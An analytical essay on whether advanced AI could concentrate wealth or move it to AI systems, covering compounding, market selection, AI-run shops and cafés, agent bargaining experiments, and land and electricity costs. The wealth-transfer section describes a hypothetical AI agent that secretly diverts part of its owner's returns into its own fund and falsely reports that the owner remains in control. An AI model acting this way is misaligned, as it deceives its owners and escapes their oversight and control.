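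The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology remove it. That would support Goldstein and Salib, but falling production costs could explain the same pattern without any reduction in profits. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading companies operate at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing customers.

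Competition from cheap followers may also be weaker than it looks. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading companies are themselves cutting the cost of any given level of performance. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes to serving customers rather than training models, and revenue has grown too, but few newcomers could raise a comparable sum.

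Goldstein and Salib imagine a competitive AI market in 2045. World output has reached $672 trillion, and four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each earns $100 billion and together they keep 0.06% of world output. Most of the benefit goes to others. Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality could fall as a result, but they warn that a monopoly elsewhere in the supply chain, such as in chip manufacturing, might capture the gains.

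The scenario is weaker evidence about the distribution of wealth than it seems. The four companies pay out the other $39.6 trillion of their revenue, mostly for computing and energy. In an automated economy, nearly all of that becomes income for whoever owns the chips, buildings and power stations. Competition can remove the extra profit that comes from having no rivals, but investors will not build data centres without an ordinary return, and ordinary returns drive the spiral that Trammell and Patel describe.

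Lower prices would still make buyers better off, including people with very small incomes, but would not increase those people's share of capital.

### Influence in the hands of a few owners

In the example's concentrated economy, people would still own everything, so humanity as a whole would keep its influence. The owners could decide to build hospitals instead of data centres and change their minds a year later. Nearly everyone else would have lost the ability to make such choices, including people whose living standards had risen many times over.

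Control of public companies is already unequal, because shareholders generally vote in proportion to the shares they hold. The wealthiest 1% of US households own 54% of the public stock held by households, so they could outvote the other 99% if households voted all of it directly. At present, employees, customers and elected governments also constrain what companies do. If companies came to need few employees and sold little to ordinary households, ownership would matter more. People with little or no ownership would then depend mainly on political power to change the outcome, for instance through taxes on capital or public ownership of shares.

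Trammell and Patel also assume that the owners remain human. As thezvi points out, their conclusion requires people to keep holding most of the capital and to invest it sensibly when AI systems think far better than people do.

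## Whether AI systems could gain wealth at the expense of human owners

If people own the AI systems, whatever those systems earn is human income, so market competition alone doesn't transfer wealth to AI. Suppose two delivery companies are worth $100 million each, and one installs AI and takes all of the other's customers. If its value doubles and its rival's drops to zero, $100 million has moved from one group of shareholders to another, and the AI system still owns nothing.

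This remains true even if competition is taken to its limit. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes a scenario in which everyone hands their savings to equally capable AI agents and asks for the highest return. The agent whose investments grow fastest buys or merges with the others until one conglomerate owns nearly everything. People are still its shareholders, but some hold enormous stakes and others almost nothing, depending on how lucky their agents were early on.

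AI systems could gain wealth at people's expense only if they owned assets, or if they directed assets and no one could overrule their decisions in practice. Here, "AI wealth" means assets of either kind.

### How wealth could pass to AI

The law currently prevents AI systems from owning property directly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the law does not treat AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities, so courts have to divide rights and duties among people. A corporation can own property, make contracts and be sued, but Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires directors to be human. In a non-binding 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage.

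Some businesses already describe AI as an owner. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop set up by the start-up Andon Labs, describes itself on its website as the city's first "AI-owned" boutique. The site is signed "Luna, Owner", and Luna is the AI agent that manages the shop. These words have no legal effect, so any profits would belong to a company and its human shareholders.

AI could also gain control through a company that, in practice, acts on no person's behalf. For example, a trust might own the company, while the trustee and the company's directors sign whatever an AI system recommends. The company would meet the requirement for human directors and its profits would legally belong to people, but no person would decide how to use the money.

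Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. The human owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. No contract or payment would count as the company's without the certificate, so a court could trace every action to an identifiable owner. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to be able to punish AI systems directly, by taking away money and computing capacity that the systems need for their goals.

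The proposal would keep legal ownership with people, but it could weaken their control. Arbel and colleagues expect badly governed A-corps to waste their resources and fail, leaving companies whose goals generally match those of their senior AI managers. These companies would be easier to deter because they would respond consistently to fines. Human owners would keep their influence only if they could replace a manager whose goals differed from theirs. Other proposals would let AI systems own property outright, partly to give them a reason to avoid conflict.

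An AI agent might also gain wealth by diverting some of its owner's returns. Suppose it manages $1 million, earns 10% a year, and secretly moves a tenth of each year's return into a fund for its own purposes. If the fund also earns 10% and reinvests everything, the owner has $74 million after 50 years and the agent's fund has $43 million, or 37% of the total. The two are equal after about 76 years. The owner's wealth grows 9% a year throughout, so the owner may have no complaint.

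The diverted money would still legally belong to the owner, who could recover it if they found it. AI systems could therefore keep it only if auditing stayed weak for a very long time, or if they could hide money better than other AI systems could search for it.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Once AI systems have some wealth, a difference in growth rates is enough to change the balance. If human wealth grows at the rate gH and AI wealth at gA, then

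human wealth / AI wealth after t years = starting ratio × exp((gH − gA) × t),

where exp is the exponential function. If people start with 99% of all wealth, the starting ratio is 99. The two sides are equal once AI's faster growth has cancelled that factor of 99, which takes ln(99), or about 4.6, divided by the gap in growth rates.

| AI's lead in growth | Years until people hold 50% | Until they hold 10% | Until they hold 1% |
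|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 460 | 679 | 919 |
| 5 points a year | 92 | 136 | 184 |
| 20 points a year | 23 | 34 | 46 |

With a gap of 5 points, cutting AI's starting share from 1% to 0.01% would only double the time to equality, from 92 years to 184. If AI began with nothing, however, it would have nothing to compound, so it would first need to gain wealth through one of the routes to ownership or control.

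AI systems could gain a growing share of wealth just by saving more of their returns than people do, as rich families can relative to poor ones. If both earned 10% a year, but people spent half of their returns and AI systems reinvested everything, people's wealth would grow by 5% a year and AI systems' wealth by 10%. A 50% tax on the AI systems' returns would close this gap, provided a government could identify those returns and collect the money.

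A lead of 20 points would be much harder to sustain than one of 5 points, which could result from ordinary differences in saving. As AI came to hold most of the wealth, the growth rate of its wealth would approach that of the whole economy, so the economy would have to grow more than 20% a year to maintain the lead. The 23-year figure therefore depends on extraordinary economic growth.

### When better-informed investors take over

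Economists have studied whether markets shift wealth to the investors with the most accurate beliefs. *Evolution and market behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) models investors who follow different rules for saving and for choosing assets. In the model, if one investor's rule gives the highest expected growth in their share of wealth, that investor eventually owns everything.

In an invented example, each year has a 60% chance of being wet and a 40% chance of being dry. One asset pays out only after wet years and the other only after dry years, and everyone reinvests all their money. AI systems know the odds and put 60% of their money into the wet-year asset, while people think the odds are even and split their money equally between the two.

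After a wet year, AI wealth rises by 20% relative to human wealth, because AI systems held 60 cents of the winning asset for every 50 cents that people held. After a dry year, it falls by 20%. In a typical decade with six wet years and four dry ones, AI gains about 22% relative to people, or roughly 2% a year. If AI started with 1% of all wealth, it would catch up with people in about 228 years. The trend could be hard to notice because it involves no theft and people do better in 40% of the years.

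If people made a smaller mistake and thought the chance of a wet year was 55%, AI's lead would be 0.5 points a year instead of 2. The lead also depends on saving. If AI systems spent 2% of their wealth each year on electricity and research, that spending would almost exactly cancel the original 2-point lead.

People could also protect themselves without knowing the odds. If 51% of all money is in the wet-year asset, someone who puts 51% of their own money there, and the rest in the dry-year asset, receives a share of the total payout equal to their share of the total investment, whatever the weather. An investor who holds every asset in proportion to its market value therefore keeps a constant share of total wealth against even the best-informed rivals, as long as they all save at the same rate. Index funds apply this principle to the shares of hundreds of companies.

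Later work narrowed the original result. *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), explains that investors with correct beliefs win if everyone is equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. If markets are incomplete, optimists may bid up prices so far that better-informed investors sensibly spend more and save less, and so lose their wealth. In another model the survey cites, informed investors pay for their information, and uninformed investors survive.

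Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, note that selection for correct beliefs can also fail when consumption grows too quickly. An AI boom might produce such growth, so the theory does not guarantee that the best forecasters would end up with all the wealth. In all these models, investors own what they invest. If a person owns the AI system that makes the forecasts, that person gains the wealth, and market selection only shifts wealth among owners.

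### Why owning today's capital may not be enough

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people would probably lose most of their share of wealth even if nobody used force and people owned all the capital when AI took off. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland. The new economy needed factories, mines and railways, which earned higher returns than land and were much easier to expand. Industrialists started with far less wealth than landowners but overtook them. Millidge expects AI to create new forms of capital in the same way, including some that nobody can yet predict.

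Human owners could in principle keep their share of total wealth by investing in everything, but index funds hold mainly established companies, while most growth in a technological revolution comes from new companies in a few new industries. Suppose established companies make up 95% of an economy's wealth and grow 3% a year, while new companies make up the other 5% and grow 20% a year. Someone who owned every established company and none of the new ones would be 81% richer after 20 years, but their share of total wealth would have halved, from 95% to 47%. If they also owned four fifths of the new companies, their share would fall only from 99% to 89%.

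Small investors already have little access to young private companies, and Millidge adds that the best new companies often need little outside money. Many industrialists started with a loan for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits.

Better-informed buyers also capture some of the value when owners sell or rent out their assets. Suppose a field brings in £100 a year as a farm, and an industrialist could earn £1,000 from a factory on it. A landlord who knows only farming might gladly accept a rent of £150, which leaves the industrialist £850. To get all the gains, the landlord would need to know what the land was worth to each possible tenant and charge accordingly. Millidge expects people to be in the landlord's position when dealing with independent AI agents.

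If people lost just 1% of their share of wealth in each round of growth, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that established owners today keep less than half of the value growth creates. If people's share halved every round, it would be under 1% after seven rounds.

This calculation assumes that people never regain any of the wealth they lose to AI systems. If AI systems gained 1% of human wealth each round but people regained 3% of AI wealth, through taxes or good bargains, the human share would settle at 75%. A steady loss of wealth to AI systems therefore does not by itself show that people would end up with almost nothing.

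Established owners can lose wealth to newcomers without losing it to AI. The founders who overtook them in the past were people, and under current law the founders of AI companies are people too. Millidge's argument about new capital convincingly explains why fortunes change hands, but the wealth would go to AI systems only if the newcomers are AI agents that keep their own earnings, or if managers stop answering to owners. Millidge regards the second possibility as serious, and thinks people could lose practical control long before they lose ownership.

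### What happened to the landed aristocracies

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of Europe's landowning nobility. In the eighteenth century, nobles owned most of the important capital and dominated politics in much of Europe, so they seemed ideally placed to profit from industry. Within 100 to 200 years, they had little or no importance.

One reply is that many of the landowners' heirs are still rich, but Britain is a favourable example because its titled nobility was always tiny. England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707, while Europe had perhaps 3–4 million nobles, about 2% of its population. The families people notice today are also the ones that survived. To settle the question, historians would have to follow a whole group of landowning families from before industrialisation, including those that sold up or died out.

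Both sides could be right, because a family can stay rich while its share of the economy becomes negligible. A minor heir today has better medicine and easier travel than a great lord had in 1750, but far less say over how the country is run. Millidge expects a similar relative disempowerment for people, who would live very comfortably while their share of power shrinks.

The comparison is weaker evidence about peaceful competition, because revolutions and land reforms took many estates by force, notably in France and Russia. In Britain, landowners mostly kept their legal rights, but inheritance taxes added to their losses from cheap imported grain. It is hard to tell how much of their share the aristocrats would have lost through markets alone.

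The aristocrats' rivals also worked for themselves. If aristocrats had owned 99% of the capital, and 99% of industrialists and engineers had worked to enrich them, their rivals would have had little advantage. Aligned AI could put people in roughly the same position as these hypothetical aristocrats.

### Whether people could copy a winning strategy

Christiano (2019) gives a general version of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI system controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI system has. If every group can copy whatever the AI system does, the groups and the AI system should all do equally well on average, and people should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor.

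"Stealing" here means copying. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible when it can serve many purposes, so people can decide later how to use it. If the assumption holds, gH equals gA in the compounding formula and the ratio stays at 99.

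The most important requirement is that people have aligned AI that is as capable as the unaligned system. If developers could build powerful AI only with goals of its own, people would have no comparable AI aligned with them. Christiano considers this the most likely way for the assumption to fail, and lists ten others. For example, people might be easier to manipulate than AI systems, or might hand over their resources because it seemed like a good idea at the time. AI systems with simple, explicit goals might also cooperate better than people do.

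People also have to want long-run influence enough to save for it. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI system devotes everything it has to the future while people devote only a tenth. Their 99 units then count as 9.9 against the AI system's 1, so the AI system ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which a majority might recover by taxing savers. The loss happens only once if people set aside a tenth and never spend it or its returns. If they spend part of the returns every year, their savings grow more slowly than the AI system's and their share keeps falling.

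Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be useful, and that a majority could often stop a minority directly instead of copying its strategy. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI system that defers to its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such limits. People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand.

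Christiano replied that owners could give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep the owners in control of the company and its profits. They would not have to understand every step. But they would depend on the AI system to tell them whether they were still in control, and the agent with the secret fund would tell them that they were. The reply therefore works only if AI systems are aligned well enough for owners to trust such reports.

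Christiano and Millidge disagree less than it seems, because Christiano assumes that nearly all capable AI works for people, while Millidge assumes that much of it works for itself. Millidge's remedy is to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own costs.

### Whether AI agents can support themselves

An AI system without an owner would have to earn enough to pay for its computing. Researchers have tested something close to this by letting AI agents run small businesses, although people still owned the businesses and did the physical work.

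In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and a request to make a profit. The shop lost money. The Decoder reports that Claude turned down $100 for a product worth $15, and staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a heavy loss.

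For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including records of what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. After Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but the AI chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

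The agent remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters testing the system manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

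Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where the AI manager Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy. A visitor in September found the shop empty of customers and losing money quickly.

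A café in Stockholm comes closest to testing whether an AI agent can cover its own costs. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, opened it in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. By May, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona arranged the electricity, permits and hiring competently, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory.

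*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's computing costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. An independent agent in that position could not have paid for its own computing, let alone wages and coffee.

Online businesses did no better in a larger test that Andon Labs published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, and could create other agents to help. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales.

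The agents' losses over 77 hours are weak evidence about what they could earn in a year, because many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. The café's seven months are more informative, although small cafés often fail under human managers too. Together, the results suggest that today's agents would struggle to build wealth from a small business of their own. AI systems already bring in far more money for established companies, but it goes to the companies' owners.

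### When AI agents bargain for people

Wealth could also move through everyday trade if some people had better AI agents than others. Anthropic tested this in December 2025 with 69 of its employees, giving each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and that the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

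Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were about 12–13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

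The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

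The participants were volunteers who worked for one company and traded mostly cheap household items, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. But the experiment supports Millidge's point about better-informed buyers, and shows why Christiano's argument depends on people having AI as good as their rivals'. Someone who traded a tenth of their wealth each year at a 12% disadvantage would lose 1.2% of that wealth each year. After about 58 years, they would have half as much wealth as an otherwise identical person who traded on equal terms.

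In Anthropic's market, every dollar one person lost went to another person. Such losses would enrich AI systems only if the agents on the other side could keep the money.

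## Competition for land, energy and materials

People could become poorer even if nobody cheated them and they kept everything they owned. AI businesses and people both need land, energy and raw materials. If the businesses bid up the prices of these, an income that buys more software and medicine every year could buy less food, housing and heating.

### When land is fixed

Suppose an economy cannot add land, and landowners always receive the same share of output as rent. Then

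rent per acre = land's share of output × output / number of acres.

Output is the only term that changes on the right-hand side of the equation, so rent grows in proportion to output. In a hypothetical example, output grows 100-fold while wages double.

| | Start | Output up 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of one acre | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| A worker's wage | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Land the whole wage could rent | 50 acres | 1 acre |
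| Income of someone who owns 50 acres | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |

The worker and the landowner start with the same income. Afterwards, the worker can rent one-fiftieth as much land as before, while the landowner's rental income has grown 100-fold.

Whether the worker is worse off overall depends on how much of their budget goes to land. If other prices stay the same and people always spend a fraction s of their income on land, directly or through food and housing, the worker's living standard changes by a factor of 2 / 100^s. Their living standard rises by 26% if s is 10% and falls by 37% if s is 25%. The higher income and the higher land price cancel out when s is about 15%. The formula assumes that people can always make do with less land, so it overstates the living standard of anyone already close to the minimum they need for food and shelter.

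The result depends on who owns the scarce resource and how much its supply grows. Someone who owns their home and a field that feeds them pays no rent, so the increase does them no harm, and they could sell the property for far more than before. If the scarce resource were energy and its supply grew 50-fold while output grew 100-fold, its price would only double, and the worker could afford the same amount as before.

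The example also assumes that land's share of output stays constant. The share would fall if producers could easily replace land with other things, for example by building upwards or growing food in stacked trays. It would rise if they could not, and rents would then grow faster than output.

### How a rich economy could fail to feed people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this competition could lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. In their scenario, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become less affordable even as total output grows. If AI also uses a resource more productively than people do, owners have a reason to move that resource out of human use. An acre that would earn $1,000 under wheat or $100,000 under a data centre will probably be converted unless its owner refuses or the law forbids it.

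They also expect companies to neglect the supply chains that people depend on, because serving AI would pay more. Goods that need little besides computing could still be plentiful, so a person might have unlimited films and an excellent private tutor but be unable to afford a warm flat.

The argument from people's falling share of GDP is weaker on its own. A bakery closes when its customers can no longer cover the cost of flour, rent and energy, so a fall in their share of GDP threatens it only if resource prices rise beyond what they can pay. Shared infrastructure is an exception. Suppose a port costs $10 million a year to run, and industrial cargo pays $9 million of that. If the industrial cargo moves elsewhere, food importers must pay ten times as much or lose the port.

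Kulveit and colleagues add that markets could become too fast and complex for people to take part in, and they compare people excluded in this way to cattle on an industrial farm. The comparison fits a loss of influence better than poverty, because cattle are fed but have no control over how the farm is run.

### Korinek and Stiglitz on scarce inputs

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) reaches a similar result with a model in which machines can do everything workers do. Output depends on capital, such as factories, and on the total of human and machine labour. Adding machine labour at first lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. Investors then build more factories to go with the extra labour. In the simplest version of the model, this returns wages to their old level,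 but workers' share of income still falls towards zero.

The pessimistic result, in which wages do not recover, depends on the assumption that production needs at least one input, such as land, that cannot expand and has no adequate substitute. Under that assumption, the scarce input eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the input's owners collect all the gains.

Workers can lose even if production doesn't need a scarce resource such as land, as long as they consume one themselves. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, rich owners of capital take the homes near a city's centre, and workers move to the edge and spend more time commuting. The workers are worse off even though their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before.

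The paper ends with a more speculative scenario, in which people do not or cannot own highly intelligent AI systems. Like people, these systems need resources to run and multiply, but they become more efficient much faster. At first they mostly need things like silicon, for which people have little direct use, so people gain from trading with them. Later they compete with people for land and energy, driving up prices. The human population could then decline without famine, as more and more people decide they cannot afford to raise children.

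### Wages below subsistence

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below the minimum needed to stay alive is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years.

His argument uses a standard production function,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour including AI, K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, and under competition each equals the share of output that its input receives. The wage is a × Y / L. If labour and capital both grow n-fold on the same land, with no change in technology, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), so it falls.

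Better technology can offset this fall. The table assumes that land receives 10% of output, technology doubles, and every starting value is 1.

| Labour and capital | Output | Wage in ordinary goods | Wage in land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1.59 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 126 | 1.26 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

When labour and capital have grown 1,000-fold, workers can buy as many ordinary goods as they could at the start but only a thousandth as much land. A technological advance that raises all output by the same proportion doesn't change how much land workers can buy, because it raises wages and rents equally. To make land more affordable, people would need technology that gets more food or housing out of each acre.

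How quickly wages fall to subsistence depends on what people need. Suppose a worker earns 20 times the subsistence wage and technology stops improving. If subsistence means a basket of ordinary goods, labour and capital must grow about ten-trillion-fold before the wage drops to that level. If it means a fixed area of land, 20-fold growth is enough. Real needs lie between these extremes, but the model doesn't show where.

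Barnett assumes that some essential inputs cannot grow through investment, and that technological progress must eventually run out. He supports the second assumption by noting that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing reason to expect a limit eventually, but not within a century.

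The 20-year forecast depends more on a shortage of equipment and infrastructure. AI capacity can grow as fast as factories can make chips, while railways and other physical infrastructure take much longer to build. For a time there might be far too many AI workers for the available equipment, and wages would fall. But investors would have a strong incentive to build more, so the shortage would be temporary. Barnett himself thinks rapid innovation could keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives.

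In an economy of people alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the population shrinks and labour becomes scarce again. This no longer holds if AI can do the same work with less energy than a human body needs. Restrepo derives an upper limit on wages, equal to the cost of the compute that could replace a worker. More expensive energy would raise this limit, but the limit could still be too low for workers to buy food.

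### Whether people could still meet their needs

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people vastly better off, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments. The three have an interest in this conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. The conclusion follows for anyone who owns enough assets, but not for people who have none.

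Another reply is that human needs would be tiny beside a much larger economy, especially if energy supply kept growing. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1% of the energy Earth receives from the sun, but the share is closer to 0.01%, since people use roughly 20 terawatts and sunlight delivers over 170,000. Energy use could therefore grow almost 10,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, although capturing all of it would leave none for crops. Abundant energy would thus postpone the problem for about 300 years if energy use grew at a familiar rate of 3% a year, but for only about 65 years at 15%, in the kind of boom that some expect from AI.

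A large economy could also pay for basic needs by taxing resource rents. If the owners of land and other natural resources still received 5% of total income, as Trammell and Patel estimate they do today, a 20% tax on that income would raise 1% of output. After 100-fold growth, that would be as much as today's entire output. Korinek and Stiglitz note that such a tax does little economic damage, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of land.

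But the money buys less than it seems to, because resource prices have risen too. A 20% tax on land rent always raises just enough to rent 20% of the land, however large the economy becomes. If people need a tenth of the land for food and homes, a 10% tax will cover it, but if they need half, the tax must be 50%. The reply is therefore strongest for resources of which people need only a small fraction, which probably include energy in a much larger economy. Farmland is a harder case. The reply also depends on a government willing to pass the money on to citizens.

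Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people's access to resources directly. If people could not transfer the land they own, rising prices would not force them off it. Because energy gets used up, people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rose with its price. The ban on transferring land matters because people might be less patient than AI systems, which could also outbid any human buyer. But the ban would also stop owners from selling when they had good reason to, and people who own no land would have to be given some. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that the plan works only if AI systems respect property rights.

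### Data centres and household electricity bills

Electricity is an early test because data centres and households often buy it from the same grid. US households paid an average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, 4.9% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates* (2026) reports that household rates roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation.

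The timing fits the AI boom, but electricity bills also cover fuel, power lines and repairs, and a new data centre can raise some of these costs while lowering others. In a hypothetical example, a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and a new data centre adds 2 billion to its sales.

| | Before | Existing lines are enough | New lines cost $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network cost per kWh | 6.0¢ | 5.0¢ | 6.7¢ |
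| Cost of generating power per kWh | 5.0¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| Price per kWh | 11.0¢ | 10.5¢ | 12.2¢ |

The extra demand makes generation more expensive in both cases. If the old lines have spare capacity, however, the price falls because customers spread the lines' $600 million annual cost over more electricity. If the utility has to build new lines, the price rises by about 11% when everyone is charged for them and stays at 10.5 cents when the data centre pays for them.

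Studies of wholesale markets, where utilities buy power, find that data centres raise prices, as the resource argument predicts. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationwide and by 15% in Northern Virginia by 2025. In their preferred scenario, the national increase reaches 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money paid to generators goes to plants that could already cover their costs at the old price, so the owners of these plants gain from scarcity much as the landowner does in the fixed-land example.

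The effect on household bills is much less clear. An MIT working paper that EconoTimes summarises used utility data from 2010 to 2024 and found that the arrival of data centres raised household prices by 2.1%. The effect was largest at investor-owned utilities, and there was no increase at customer-owned cooperatives. At July's price, 2.1% is a little under 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price rise over the previous year.

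A University of Southern California study found nearly the reverse pattern. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, an energy think tank brief co-written by one of the study's researchers, reports that doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a 0.62% increase in household prices, or less than $1 a month. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and utilities owned by local governments, with no statistically significant effect at investor-owned ones. The studies cover different years and use different methods, but because they disagree, neither is a safe guide to which customers pay.

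EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) estimates that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by roughly 4% between 2015 and 2024, because utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales. EPRI is a research institute funded largely by the electricity industry. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) compared areas around new data centres with places that previously had similar bills. It found an increase of about $0.90 a month, too small to distinguish from chance, but warned that utilities' costs often take years to reach household bills.

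Data centres have probably had a small effect on the average household's electricity bill so far, and may even have lowered it. AI's share of any increase would be smaller, because data centres also run websites, payrolls and video services.

However, past effects may be a poor guide to the next few years. NCEA points out that most of the planned data centres do not exist yet, and that several regions will have less spare generating capacity by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity that year, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the energy consultancy E3, describes several interacting causes of higher rates, but links growing demand, mainly from data centres, to higher capacity prices in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Capacity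 prices are what power stations receive for promising to be available when demand peaks.

The effect of data centres on household bills will depend largely on who pays for new power lines and power stations. Latitude Media reports that Columbia University researchers found that inflation-adjusted electricity rates had fallen where demand grew most, but one of them, Robin Millican, cautioned that "this outcome is not automatic". More than 300 organisations have joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and Anthropic says it will cover price increases caused by its data centres. EconoTimes notes that the companies' announcements include no before-and-after figures for household bills.

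Competition for electricity is also easier on consumers, because companies can build more power stations. The small effects on bills so far therefore do not show that people would be equally safe when competing for farmland or city sites.

### The votes of November 2026

Public opinion has turned against data centres faster than the studies of household bills would justify. In Heatmap Pro polls cited by NCEA, the share of people who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in the summer of 2025 to 53% a year later.

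On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count (quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They opposed data centres in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in the Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other communities in the state approved outright bans. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

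Electricity costs were one of several reasons for the opposition. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over pollution. The results show strong opposition in these communities, but they are not evidence that data centres raised anyone's bill. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the near-unanimous results probably overstate national opposition. Still, an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

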